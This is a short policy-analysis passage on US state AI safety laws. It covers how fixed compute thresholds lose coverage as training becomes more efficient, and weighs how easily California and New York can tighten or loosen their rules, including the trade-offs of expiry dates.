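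A fixed computing threshold can stop covering models of a given capability as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for that capability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and fall outside the state laws. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. The legislature has to pass them, so tightening a rule faces the same obstacles as loosening it.

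New York's office can make some corrections itself by issuing regulations that add reporting duties. This makes the law easier to tighten than to loosen, which helps it withstand race pressure but could leave a useless requirement in place until the legislature acts. An expiry date, like the one on the June draft's override, would force lawmakers to reconsider a rule. But on a safety law, it would also give companies that want weaker rules a date to prepare for, and the law would lapse if they blocked a vote to renew it.
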